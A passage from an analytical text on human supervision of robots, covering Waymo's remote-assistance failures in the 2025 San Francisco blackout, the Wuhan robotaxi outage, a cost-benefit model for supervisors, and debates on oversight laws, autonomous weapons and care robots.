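| Ordinary day | Usually 2 to 6 | None |
| Worst day in 1,000 | About 12 | 4,000 |
| Time to clear the worst day's vehicles | An hour | 200 hours, or more than eight days |

When failures are independent, each stopped vehicle blocks the road for about an hour, so 4,000 failures over 1,000 days cause 4,000 vehicle-hours of obstruction. If the same number of failures over that period are shared, so that many vehicles stop at once, the crews can't keep up and each vehicle waits about 100 hours on average, which comes to 400,000 vehicle-hours.

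Real fleets fall between the two columns. If only a tenth of each vehicle's failures were shared, the whole fleet would still stop about once in 27 years. Daily statistics are a poor guide to this risk. A fleet with only shared failures has a 69% chance of going a year without a failure, so its record would probably look better than that of the fleet that loses four vehicles a day.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

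On a Saturday shortly before Christmas 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark along major roads. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area at the time, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*.

*Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains what happened next. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where each driver halts and then crosses in turn. But a car sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution when it first put the cars on the road, and it had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many cars reached dark signals at once that requests came in faster than staff could answer them. The cars waited, and some blocked junctions.

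A commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS) noted that some images showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Staff might have had to move particular cars first to free the rest, which is difficult if they handle each request separately.

Waymo's cars stopped almost 1,600 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Some other accounts give a figure of more than 1,500 stalled taxis, but this must be a count of stoppages, including repeat stops by the same car, because Waymo had only about half that many cars in the area. The figure covers stops of two minutes or longer, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Pictures of idle cars made the breakdown look somewhat larger than it was because, as Gizmodo pointed out, Waymo had deliberately parked some of them at the roadside until it could return them to their depots.

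Waymo replied to its critics that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. If all the long stops happened at dark signals, there was roughly one long stop for every four or five successful crossings, though a car that waited and then crossed may count in both figures. The software could evidently handle a dark junction most of the time, but a single stationary car can block a narrow street for everyone behind it.

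### What the blackout cost the emergency services

During a blackout in San Francisco, six Waymo cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven more blocked the road at Alamo Square, according to the Ukrainian site GSMinfo, which summarized Fast Company's review of public records. Calls to 911 rose by 40%, presumably in large part because of the blackout itself. Dispatchers also had to call Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the phone with the company. KQED reports that one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes.

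San Francisco's supervisors, the city's legislators, questioned Waymo at a public hearing on 2 March 2026. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) says in its summary that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

Mayor Daniel Lurie told reporters he had asked Waymo's co-chief executive to get the cars off the road immediately, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. The company paused its service and directed the cars to pull over, but people had to retrieve some of them. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had carried out 62 retrievals, and that first responders had moved a car in two cases.

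### How remote assistance works

The remote staff who should have answered the cars don't drive them. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about such staff in February 2026, and their replies appear in letters released by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. One of the companies, Motional, describes its procedure in some detail:

1. The software detects a situation it can't resolve, such as unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point. It stops the car and sends a request, with information about the scene and a proposed plan.
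2. A remote worker approves the plan or suggests another path, for instance two lane changes to get round a blocked area.
3. The software checks the surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it detects no danger.
4. If this doesn't solve the problem, the car stays put and Motional may send someone to it.

Waymo's software can also reject a remote worker's suggestion, and all the companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Markey's office, cites a case in which federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. The software can therefore fail to catch a remote worker's mistake.

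In February 2026, Waymo said in a blog post quoted by Futurism that about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide at any given time. KQED instead reports that the company employs 70, for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles. This is a large difference, because keeping one post staffed day and night takes at least four full-time employees. If 70 were on duty, each had about 43 cars to look after. Half of Waymo's remote staff work overseas, and a signal takes about 250 milliseconds to reach them, compared with 150 for those in the United States. The extra tenth of a second could matter for a moving car, but hardly for one that has been waiting at a junction for minutes.

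Only Waymo's Event Response Team, in the United States, can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Its members can prompt the car to drive forward a short distance at two miles an hour to clear a traffic lane. Waymo told Markey that they had never done so outside training, according to Interaksyon's article of the same title. If so, they didn't do so during the blackout two months earlier, when clearing a lane would have let an ambulance or a fire engine through.

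None of the seven companies would reveal how often their cars request help. Motional came closest, writing that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. These figures are shares, so the total number of requests could have risen or fallen.

### How a queue builds up

Real request rates aren't available, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 70 remote workers each take 30 seconds to handle a request, so they clear 140 a minute. If 200 arrive every minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute. After an hour, 3,600 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one will wait about 26 minutes.

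| Requests per minute | Waiting after an hour | Delay for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | Few, if any | Seconds |
| 150 | 600 | About 4 minutes |
| 200 | 3,600 | About 26 minutes |
| 280 | 8,400 | An hour |

A manager who sees 130 requests a minute and almost no delay has little warning that a modest increase will produce a long queue. The delay also continues after the power returns. If requests then fell from 200 a minute to 50, the staff would need another 40 minutes to clear the backlog.

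These estimates would overstate the queues in a single city, because a car that is waiting for an answer sends no further requests. Suppose 800 cars each need a check after every four minutes of driving. They send 200 requests a minute at first, but as cars stop to wait, fewer are left to send new ones. The queue levels off at about 240 cars, with waits of less than two minutes.

The delays are much longer if each request takes more time to answer. A worker might need two minutes to make sense of a jammed junction on a screen, and at that rate the same 70 people clear only 35 requests a minute. The queue then levels off at about 660 of the 800 cars, each waiting about 19 minutes. A blackout can therefore add to delays by making junctions harder to interpret, as well as by increasing the number of requests. Nobody outside Waymo can tell which example is closer to what happened. SFCTA notes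 that the company declined at the hearing to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders. Police officers and firefighters had trouble reaching the company when they needed it to move its cars.

### The reserve nobody hired

A service sold as driverless can depend on a small reserve of people whom its passengers never see. When that reserve runs out, the service depends on police officers and firefighters, who never agreed to this role. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency management department, complained that they become "default roadside assistance". At the hearing, Waymo and city officials agreed that the company relied too much on first responders to remove its cars.

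Public employees do this work on ordinary days too. Futurism, which also drew on Fast Company's reporting, writes that the city's transport agency had to create a dispatch category called "Driverless Car Incidents", and that its calls to Waymo to resolve them have taken about 20 minutes on average. According to SFist (2026), CNN found that Waymo's staff had asked emergency services to check on passengers who didn't get out, some of whom were drunk and asleep. A human taxi driver would have tried to wake them first. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. This training is useful, but it prepares public employees to do part of the company's work.

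Like the port in the earlier example, Waymo has a reason not to keep extra remote staff for rare emergencies. It would pay their whole cost, while the city bears part of the harm from not having them. Public services are a poor substitute because the emergency that strands the cars also keeps them busy. In an earthquake, firefighters might have to choose between digging for survivors and pushing a taxi out of the way. The engineer Philip Koopman told Reuters, in a report carried by Cyprus Mail, that the blackout was only a warning.

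Human drivers also burden the emergency services, through crashes, breakdowns and drunk driving. Waymo claims that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers do, so they may prevent more ambulance trips than they delay. But the delays are concentrated on a few days when ambulances are already scarce, so a city may still need protection against them even if it benefits on average.

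### Fireworks and floods

The next large stoppage in San Francisco came on 4 July 2026, when crowds left the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge at the same time and dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck in traffic near the Presidio (The Machine Record, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, 2026). Some of the cars, which are electric, ran out of power and needed towing. Waymo's employees and the fire department took several hours to clear the cars (Trock, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, 2026).

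A human driver can also get stuck in a jam or run out of power, but she can pull into a driveway, ask bystanders to push, or park before the battery is flat. If Waymo had anticipated the problem, someone there could have directed cars out of the area while they still had power. More staff to answer requests would have done little for cars that had already run out.

Waymo was better prepared for the storm of 18 November 2026. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026) reports that the company followed the weather forecast, reduced its fleet beforehand and paused the service at around 11 in the morning, when streets were flooding. At least two cars still got stuck, and one blocked a flooded junction. Many more cars had stopped the previous December, but the two emergencies were too different to show how much Waymo had improved.

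Pausing the service prevents its cars from blocking the streets, but it also takes them all away at once. The service was still down at three in the afternoon. People could take a bus or a taxi with a human driver, unless the flooding had stopped those too. If driverless taxis had replaced most human drivers, the same precaution would leave far more people without a way home, and Waymo might face pressure to keep its cars running in worse conditions.

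### The cars that stopped in Wuhan

In the Chinese city of Wuhan, the robotaxi service itself seems to have failed, whereas the San Francisco failure began outside the cars. On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu, stopped across Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", and an officer said 100 or more cars had stopped, according to The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Baidu reportedly had more than 500 driverless cars in the city (Hart, 2026), so the fault may have affected as few as one in five.

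*More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the cars stopped without pulling over, some in the middle lane of ring roads while traffic passed on both sides. Passengers waited for hours, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026). Police reported no injuries, though videos appeared to show other vehicles hitting some of the stopped cars.

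Stopping is the usual safe response for a robot that can't continue. Several companies told Markey that their cars will typically pull to the side of the road if they lose contact with remote staff. But a car needs working software to pull over, as the Wuhan failure showed. A taxi that stops in the middle of an elevated motorway endangers its passengers whether they stay inside or get out.

The police's phrase "system failure" could mean a bad software update, a lost data connection or a fault in Baidu's own computers, and each would need a different remedy. A second mobile network might help with a lost connection, but a second copy of a faulty program would fail along with the first.

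### What Waymo changed

After the blackout, Waymo gave its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". SFCTA's summary also lists more training for hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first. Waymo said it could now call in extra staff during major incidents, but its representatives wouldn't tell the supervisors how many.

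Fewer confirmation requests shorten the queue, but they also mean that the cars cross more dark junctions without a person's approval. If the software misjudges a certain kind of junction, every car may repeat the error, and remote staff will have fewer chances to catch it. Waymo can reasonably argue that thousands of successful crossings justify dropping some of the checks. It could also have kept those checks and hired enough people to answer the requests, so it was partly weighing human oversight against its cost.

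The city's emergency and fire departments also asked for a direct link between their warnings about areas to avoid and Waymo's software. This would help the cars stay away without anyone at Waymo having to pick up a phone. The company's representative couldn't commit to it at the hearing.

### Rules on emergencies and remote staff

California had passed AB 1777 before the blackout. KQED reports that from July 2026 the law requires driverless car companies to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. During the blackout, a dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. To meet the new standard in another blackout, a company would need hotline staff who are not also handling requests from the cars.

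The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted further rules in April 2026. According to Freedom Bunker, they let police cite a company for its cars' traffic violations and let the department impose targeted restrictions on a fleet. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the order came after three cars entered the closed construction zone and, the next day, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets.

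A regulator can suspend one bad human driver and leave the rest on the road, but when every car runs the same program, it makes sense to restrict them all until the company has corrected the fault. The DMV's restriction addressed Waymo's freeway problem while leaving its taxis running on city streets. If a city had no other way to move people, an order to stop the whole fleet would be much harder to give, even if it were well founded.

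Rules for remote staff are less developed. Markey found no federal standards for their qualifications, response times or connection delays, and he has called for federal oversight (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). After the blackout, California's DMV told Reuters that it was drafting rules on the safety, accountability and responsiveness of remote drivers. The robotics researcher Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require companies to keep backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. A limit on the number of cars per remote worker would be simpler to check, but it wouldn't guarantee enough staff for a surge in requests.

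After the Wuhan stoppage, Chinese authorities suspended new robotaxi licences, called for a review and stopped companies from adding cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). These restrictions limit how many cars the next shared failure can strand, but they also hold back companies whose cars kept running.

Cummings and Koopman proposed a more selective approach, in which a company whose fleet passed a certain size would need additional permits showing that it could handle a large-scale failure. Waymo's confirmation check supports this proposal. After the blackout, the company said it was adapting the check, which dated from its early deployment, to its current scale. Ten cars can wait for an answer at dark junctions without much trouble, so a trial with ten cars would not have revealed what happens with 800.

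## When a human supervisor reduces harm

Waymo introduced its confirmation check as a precaution, but during the San Francisco blackout, cars waiting for a person's answer blocked junctions. A supervisor can prevent harm, make no difference, or cause harm the robot alone would not have. The outcome depends at least as much on the task as on how conscientious the supervisor is.

### Four conditions

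A supervisor can prevent the harm from a failure only if:

1. she can see the error, either directly or on a display;
2. enough time remains to act before the harm is complete;
3. she knows what to do;
4. she has the authority and the means to do it.

A supervisor needs all four conditions to reduce harm. An experienced nurse with a stop button in reach can't correct a wrong dose if the robot's display shows only that it has delivered a dose. The table shows how the conditions apply to four robots, including a hypothetical surgical robot that stitches tissue by itself while a surgeon watches.

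| | Visible error | Time to act | Knowledge | Authority and means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse picking arm | A dropped item is obvious; a wrong item in a sealed box is not | Minutes or hours, until the box leaves | A new worker can learn it in a day | Yes, if she may stop the line |
| Car at speed | Often only just before the impact | A few seconds at most | Most drivers have it | Someone at the wheel has brakes; remote staff usually do not |
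| Robot lifting a patient | A carer at the bedside can see a strap slip | Several seconds, because the lift is slow | A trained carer has it | A stop button, and a way to lower the patient by hand |
| Surgical robot | Bleeding shows at once; a loose stitch may leak days later | Seconds to minutes | Only a surgeon who can finish the operation by hand | Yes, if she is in the room |

The picking arm meets the conditions fairly easily, but little is at stake. A supervisor is most useful at the patient lift, where failures are slow and visible and a fall can permanently disable someone. Even there, pressing the stop button leaves the patient hanging in a sling, so the carer must also know how to get the patient down. A surgeon who sees bleeding faces a harder problem, because she must finish the operation herself, perhaps with little recent practice at open surgery.

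A remote supervisor cannot prevent harm that happens faster than a person can react. On 23 January 2026, a child ran into a street in Santa Monica, California, from behind a double-parked vehicle. A Waymo car travelling at 17 miles an hour braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. The NTSB reports that a remote worker in Michigan called 911 after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. The worker could not have done more, because Waymo had not provided a remote brake, and even with one there would have been too little time. At that speed, a car covers about 7.6 metres a second, so with a signal delay of 0.15 seconds and a reaction time of one second, it would have travelled nearly nine metres before the worker began to brake.

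A driver in the car might not have done better. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes Waymo's claim that the car hit the child at under 6 miles an hour and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. The 14 mph estimate comes from the company's own model, which Waymo says other researchers have reviewed. It applies to a driver in "this same situation", but a careful driver who saw children and a crossing guard might already have been going more slowly.

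When a task leaves no time for intervention, people can still decide beforehand, even weeks ahead, whether the robot should do it. For example, school districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while pupils were arriving or leaving.

### What a supervisor is worth per task

A supervisor who meets the conditions may still cost more than she saves. Her net benefit per task is

p × d × r × L − f × H − c

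where

- p is the chance that the robot fails harmfully during the task;
- d is the chance that she notices in time;
- r is the chance that her intervention then works;
- L is the loss she avoids if it does;
- f is the chance that she intervenes needlessly;
- H is the harm a needless intervention does;
- c is the cost of her time.

The conditions about visibility and time determine d, and those about knowledge, authority and means determine r. L is the harm that the supervisor's intervention prevents, which is less than the whole loss if she can only reduce the damage.

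The numbers in these examples are invented. A picking arm makes 400 picks an hour and puts the wrong item in a box once in 1,000 picks. Each error costs the company $20 in returns and postage. A worker who watches the arm all the time would correct 85% of these errors, which saves 0.001 × 0.85 × $20, or 1.7 cents a pick. At $30 an hour, her time costs 7.5 cents a pick, so the company loses 5.8 cents on every pick she watches.

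If she supervises ten such arms, her time costs only 0.75 cents a pick. She will miss more errors, but she needs to catch and correct only 37.5% of them to cover her wage. If she manages 60%, the company gains 0.45 cents a pick before counting any needless stops. If she stops an arm needlessly once in 200 picks, and each stop costs $1 in lost work, those stops cost 0.5 cents a pick, and the company loses 0.05 cents a pick overall.

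In a care home, a robot that lifts patients out of bed fails and causes harm once in 10,000 lifts, with an average loss of $500,000 each time. A carer at the bedside has a 50% chance of preventing the harm. Five minutes of her time cost $2.50.

| | Arm with its own watcher | Arm sharing a watcher with nine others | Patient lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful failure (p) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
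| Chance that she notices and succeeds (d × r) | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Loss avoided (L) | $20 | $20 | $500,000 |
| Benefit per task | 1.7 cents | 1.2 cents | $25 |
| Cost of her time (c) | 7.5 cents | 0.75 cents | $2.50 |
| Net benefit, before needless interventions | −5.8 cents | 0.45 cents | $22.50 |

The carer saves ten times what her time costs, even though she is less likely to succeed than either warehouse worker and the lift fails a tenth as often as the arm. The size of the loss matters more here than her skill or the robot's record. Her time would cost more than it saves only if the lift failed less than once in 100,000 times, and a single home would need years of lifts to confirm a rate that low.

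As a robot improves, the benefit of a human supervisor can fall faster than the failure rate, because people notice a smaller share of failures when failures are rare. If the robot fails a tenth as often and the supervisor catches 30% of the failures instead of 80%, the benefit per task falls by 96%, while her wage stays the same. Inattention is therefore partly a reason to move supervisors to more useful work.

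The calculation also assumes that the robot fails equally often whether or not anyone is watching. This was false in Tempe, where Uber's reliance on the operator to brake created some of the danger she was there to prevent.

### Where money is a poor measure

By this arithmetic, one crippling fall equals 25,000 misdirected parcels. Few people would accept that exchange, though $500,000 may be a reasonable sum for a court to award. Awards depend partly on lost earnings, so an 85-year-old's broken hip can cost a care home less than the same injury to a 40-year-old. The home saves the carer's wage while the resident suffers the fall, so a net benefit to the two together doesn't make the arrangement fair.

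A robot can be too dangerous to use even when supervising it has a high net benefit. A home that does 40 lifts a day does about 146,000 in ten years. At one failure in 10,000 lifts, the robot would seriously injure 14 or 15 people without a carer present, and about seven with one. The carer is well worth her wage, but the home should probably stop using the robot because seven serious injuries are still too many.

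For losses like these, a home could first set a limit, such as one serious injury in 20 years, and then look for the cheapest arrangement that stays within it. The formula works better when the losses are all modest and of the same kind, as in the warehouse.

### Oversight that people cannot carry out

Lawmakers often require a person to oversee an automatic system without considering whether anyone can. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on software that makes or informs official decisions, for example in courts and welfare offices. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, a rule that an agency can satisfy by having an employee click "accept". Another 14 stress that staff may overrule the software. The remaining seven require "meaningful" oversight. None of the seven defines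 the term, but they suggest that the overseer must understand how the software works, consider other information, and be free to disagree with the software.

Green argues that most of the evidence is against all three approaches. London police officers who checked a face-recognition system's matches judged them correct at three times the true rate. American judges have often overruled software, but frequently to jail defendants it had recommended for release, and they were often harsher on black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. He also objects that a promise of human oversight makes faulty software look acceptable, so agencies adopt tools they would otherwise have rejected. If a maker of care robots can win approval for a worse machine by promising that a carer will be present, the supervisor's presence has again raised p.

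These findings don't transfer directly to robots, because the errors in Green's cases are unusually hard to see. For example, a judge who jails a defendant never learns whether the defendant would have committed another crime if released. Many robot failures are easy to see, such as a box dropped on a warehouse floor, so a supervisor has a better chance of catching them than of catching a bad prediction.

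Green wants a government agency to justify in writing why the software suits the decision, provide evidence that any planned human oversight works, and get public approval before using the software. He doesn't conclude that governments should let it decide alone. A hospital that plans to put one nurse in charge of six robots could be asked to meet the same requirements. It would have to show that nurses in that position catch failures, rather than just name a nurse in the safety plan.

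### When the machine has better judgement

A supervisor can also make a good system worse by overruling it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

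The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better (g = 0.46), but adding a person lowered the AI's performance when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis used the same set-up for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people managed 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

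*AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. This yielded 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 measurements allowed the second comparison. Combinations did better when people and AI had separate parts of the job. The earlier analysis had found no clear effect of this, but only three of its experiments had assigned the parts in advance. The researchers call the new finding exploratory, and their checks of the AI agents' work were small.

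In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Many robot supervisors instead leave ordinary operations alone and step in when something has visibly gone wrong. The experiments also measured average performance, but a supervisor may be worth having for one rare accident, even if her interventions slightly lower the average. Still, the experiments suggest that as a robot gets better than its supervisor at ordinary judgements, her corrections of those judgements become more harmful. A worker who no longer knows better than the robot arm which grip will hold should stop choosing grips but keep watching for dangers such as a child climbing over the fence.

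### The remote worker and the school bus

A Waymo car passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it bad advice, a clear case of a harmful intervention. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty car was driving through Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. A bus coming the other way had stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus, and the Waymo car was the first vehicle to do so.

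The car then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, four other vehicles passed the bus. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The vehicle behind followed it, but nobody was hurt.

The worker had the authority to keep the car stopped and plenty of time to decide, since the car could wait. The NTSB has not yet explained why the worker answered incorrectly. The lights may have been hard to make out on the screen, or the worker may have been careless or in a hurry. If the worker had not answered, the car would presumably have kept waiting, which was the right thing to do.

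The cars might not be safer around buses without remote staff. By late January, Austin's school district had counted 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, and Atlanta's had counted nine. These counts don't separate cars that went ahead by themselves from cars that a remote worker had cleared. Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles in December to correct their software. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. The regulator found that most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for the correction, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

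Waymo had defended its record in January, when NTSB opened its own investigation. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports the company's statements that its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses a week and that none of the incidents in question had involved a collision. Waymo also said it was confident that its cars did better than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year in Austin. Human drivers far outnumber Waymo's cars there, so the comparison should use violations per encounter. Still, the drivers of five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning, even though they could see it through the windscreen.

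A wrong "Yes" from the worker would have delayed the car by a minute or so, while a wrong "No" could have killed a child. For a question like this, Waymo could require two people to agree before the car moves, which would have little downside because the car is already stopped.

### Blame without control

The worker in Michigan may get more of the blame than the people who decided what question the car would send and what the worker would see. Elish, an anthropologist, named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A person in a "moral crumple zone" takes the blame for an accident she had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the machine and its makers.

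One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level the operators needed to know, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks of the accident, a newspaper headline blamed it primarily on human error.

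Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that stories about their mistakes left out the people who had designed the control room and put off the repairs. She opens with the crash in Tempe, which only partly fits this pattern. The operator could have prevented the collision if she had been watching the road, but Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly.

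A company that can pass the blame to a supervisor has less reason to make its robot safer. This is a reason not to hold a supervisor responsible for failures she can't see or stop. The objection doesn't apply to supervisors who meet the four conditions, because they can reasonably be expected to answer for what they do.

### Reasons that do not rest on accuracy

Even if a robot made fewer mistakes than any person, so that a supervisor could only lower its performance, some people would still want a human to make certain decisions. The philosopher John Tasioulas allows for this view in *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*. He distinguishes a robot's functionality (whether it achieves a worthwhile goal reliably, efficiently and by acceptable means) from what he calls inherent significance (whether it matters in itself that a machine is doing the job). He thinks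 people tend to neglect inherent significance because it is "somewhat nebulous and contested".

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, using its sensors and a stored description of what counts as a target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who launched it may not know exactly whom or what it will strike, or when. A drone that a pilot steers and fires remotely is not autonomous in this sense. Some drones in the Russia-Ukraine war fall in between, because software takes over on the final approach, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026).

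One argument for human supervision is that someone must answer for each killing, and nobody can put a robot on trial. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), groups including Amnesty International warn that autonomous weapons erode accountability for violations of the law. Defenders of these weapons can answer that the commander who launches one remains responsible, as she would be for a shell that hits the wrong house, and that the laws of war already apply. This answer holds if she could foresee roughly what the weapon would do, but it is weaker when the weapon searches a large area for hours, because she can honestly say she didn't expect it to attack a school bus.

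The argument from dignity is that a machine can't understand what it means to kill someone, so when it kills a person for matching a stored pattern, nobody has considered whether to spare him. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has urged for years that life-and-death decisions should never be left to machines, as ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports. Critics can reply that landmines and artillery also kill people whom nobody has considered sparing, and that people in war also kill from fear, anger or revenge. If a robot killed half as many civilians as human soldiers do, requiring a human decision would mean more civilian deaths. Supporters can answer that nobody has shown such a robot to exist, and that an army may kill more often if its soldiers don't have to make the decision.

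These arguments apply mainly to weapons aimed at people. A system that shoots down incoming missiles may have only seconds to act, so a person asked to approve each shot could fail the time condition. The argument about dignity does not apply when the target is a missile. Qubit reports that the ICRC's Cordula Droege does not want a ban on all autonomous weapons, but calls the targeting of human beings by machines a moral line that nobody should cross.

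Police forces and security firms mostly use robots to observe and raise the alarm, while people decide whether to use force. An opinion piece in Observer describes this arrangement for patrol robots in Dubai and robot dogs at American data centres. It argues that people should keep the decision because today's software can't reliably tell a drunk on the pavement from the victim of an assault, and because final judgements must rest with accountable individuals. Better software would weaken only the first of these reasons.

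People who want a human to decide for moral reasons have to apply the four conditions more strictly than people who only want fewer accidents. A soldier who approves 80 targets an hour from a list, with no time to look into any of them, hasn't weighed whether those people should die. Her approval only records her as the person responsible, and if a strike goes wrong, she is in the moral crumple zone, where she takes the blame for something she had little control over.

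### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference, held every five years. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules would be binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

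The talks ended on 21 November, when countries agreed to spend two more years on the subject. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Since the convention works by consensus, any one of the three could block a decision. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

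The expert group may now draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and limits on the rest. It noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN committee the month before.

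Some observers and former officials think supporters should be ready to negotiate a treaty outside the convention, where no single country could block it. They could then finish sooner, but the treaty would not bind countries that stayed away, which would probably include the largest makers of such weapons.

### Care and consent

In a care home, the resident's decision often matters more than a supervisor's. A resident who can choose for herself should decide whether a robot washes her. Some people would find being handled by a machine humiliating, while others would prefer it to being seen naked by a stranger. A rule that only humans may wash residents would protect the first group's dignity but override the second group's choice.

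Consent is harder to establish for a resident with dementia, who may agree in the morning and be terrified that afternoon. A robot could stop whenever she cries out or pushes it away, perhaps more dependably than a tired carer would. But always stopping is unsafe if she refuses a bath she needs to prevent an infection. Someone then has to decide whether to persuade her, wait or go ahead against her will. The argument from responsibility applies here on a smaller scale, because her family can ask a carer why she went ahead and judge her reasons.

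Requiring a person to approve every decision would also do harm. If one carer looks after 20 residents at night and has to approve each time a robot turns someone in bed, residents will lie waiting and some will get pressure sores. A resident or her family could instead agree to the turning beforehand, provided the robot stops and calls the carer if the resident resists. The carer would then have more time for each of the few residents who object.

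## How much evidence justifies removing the supervisor

A care home that lets a robot turn residents at night without a carer's approval needs good reason to expect the robot to do it safely. The home can look at the robot's record, but if a carer stood by the bed throughout, that record measures how the robot and the carer did together rather than how the robot would do alone.

### What a supervised record leaves out

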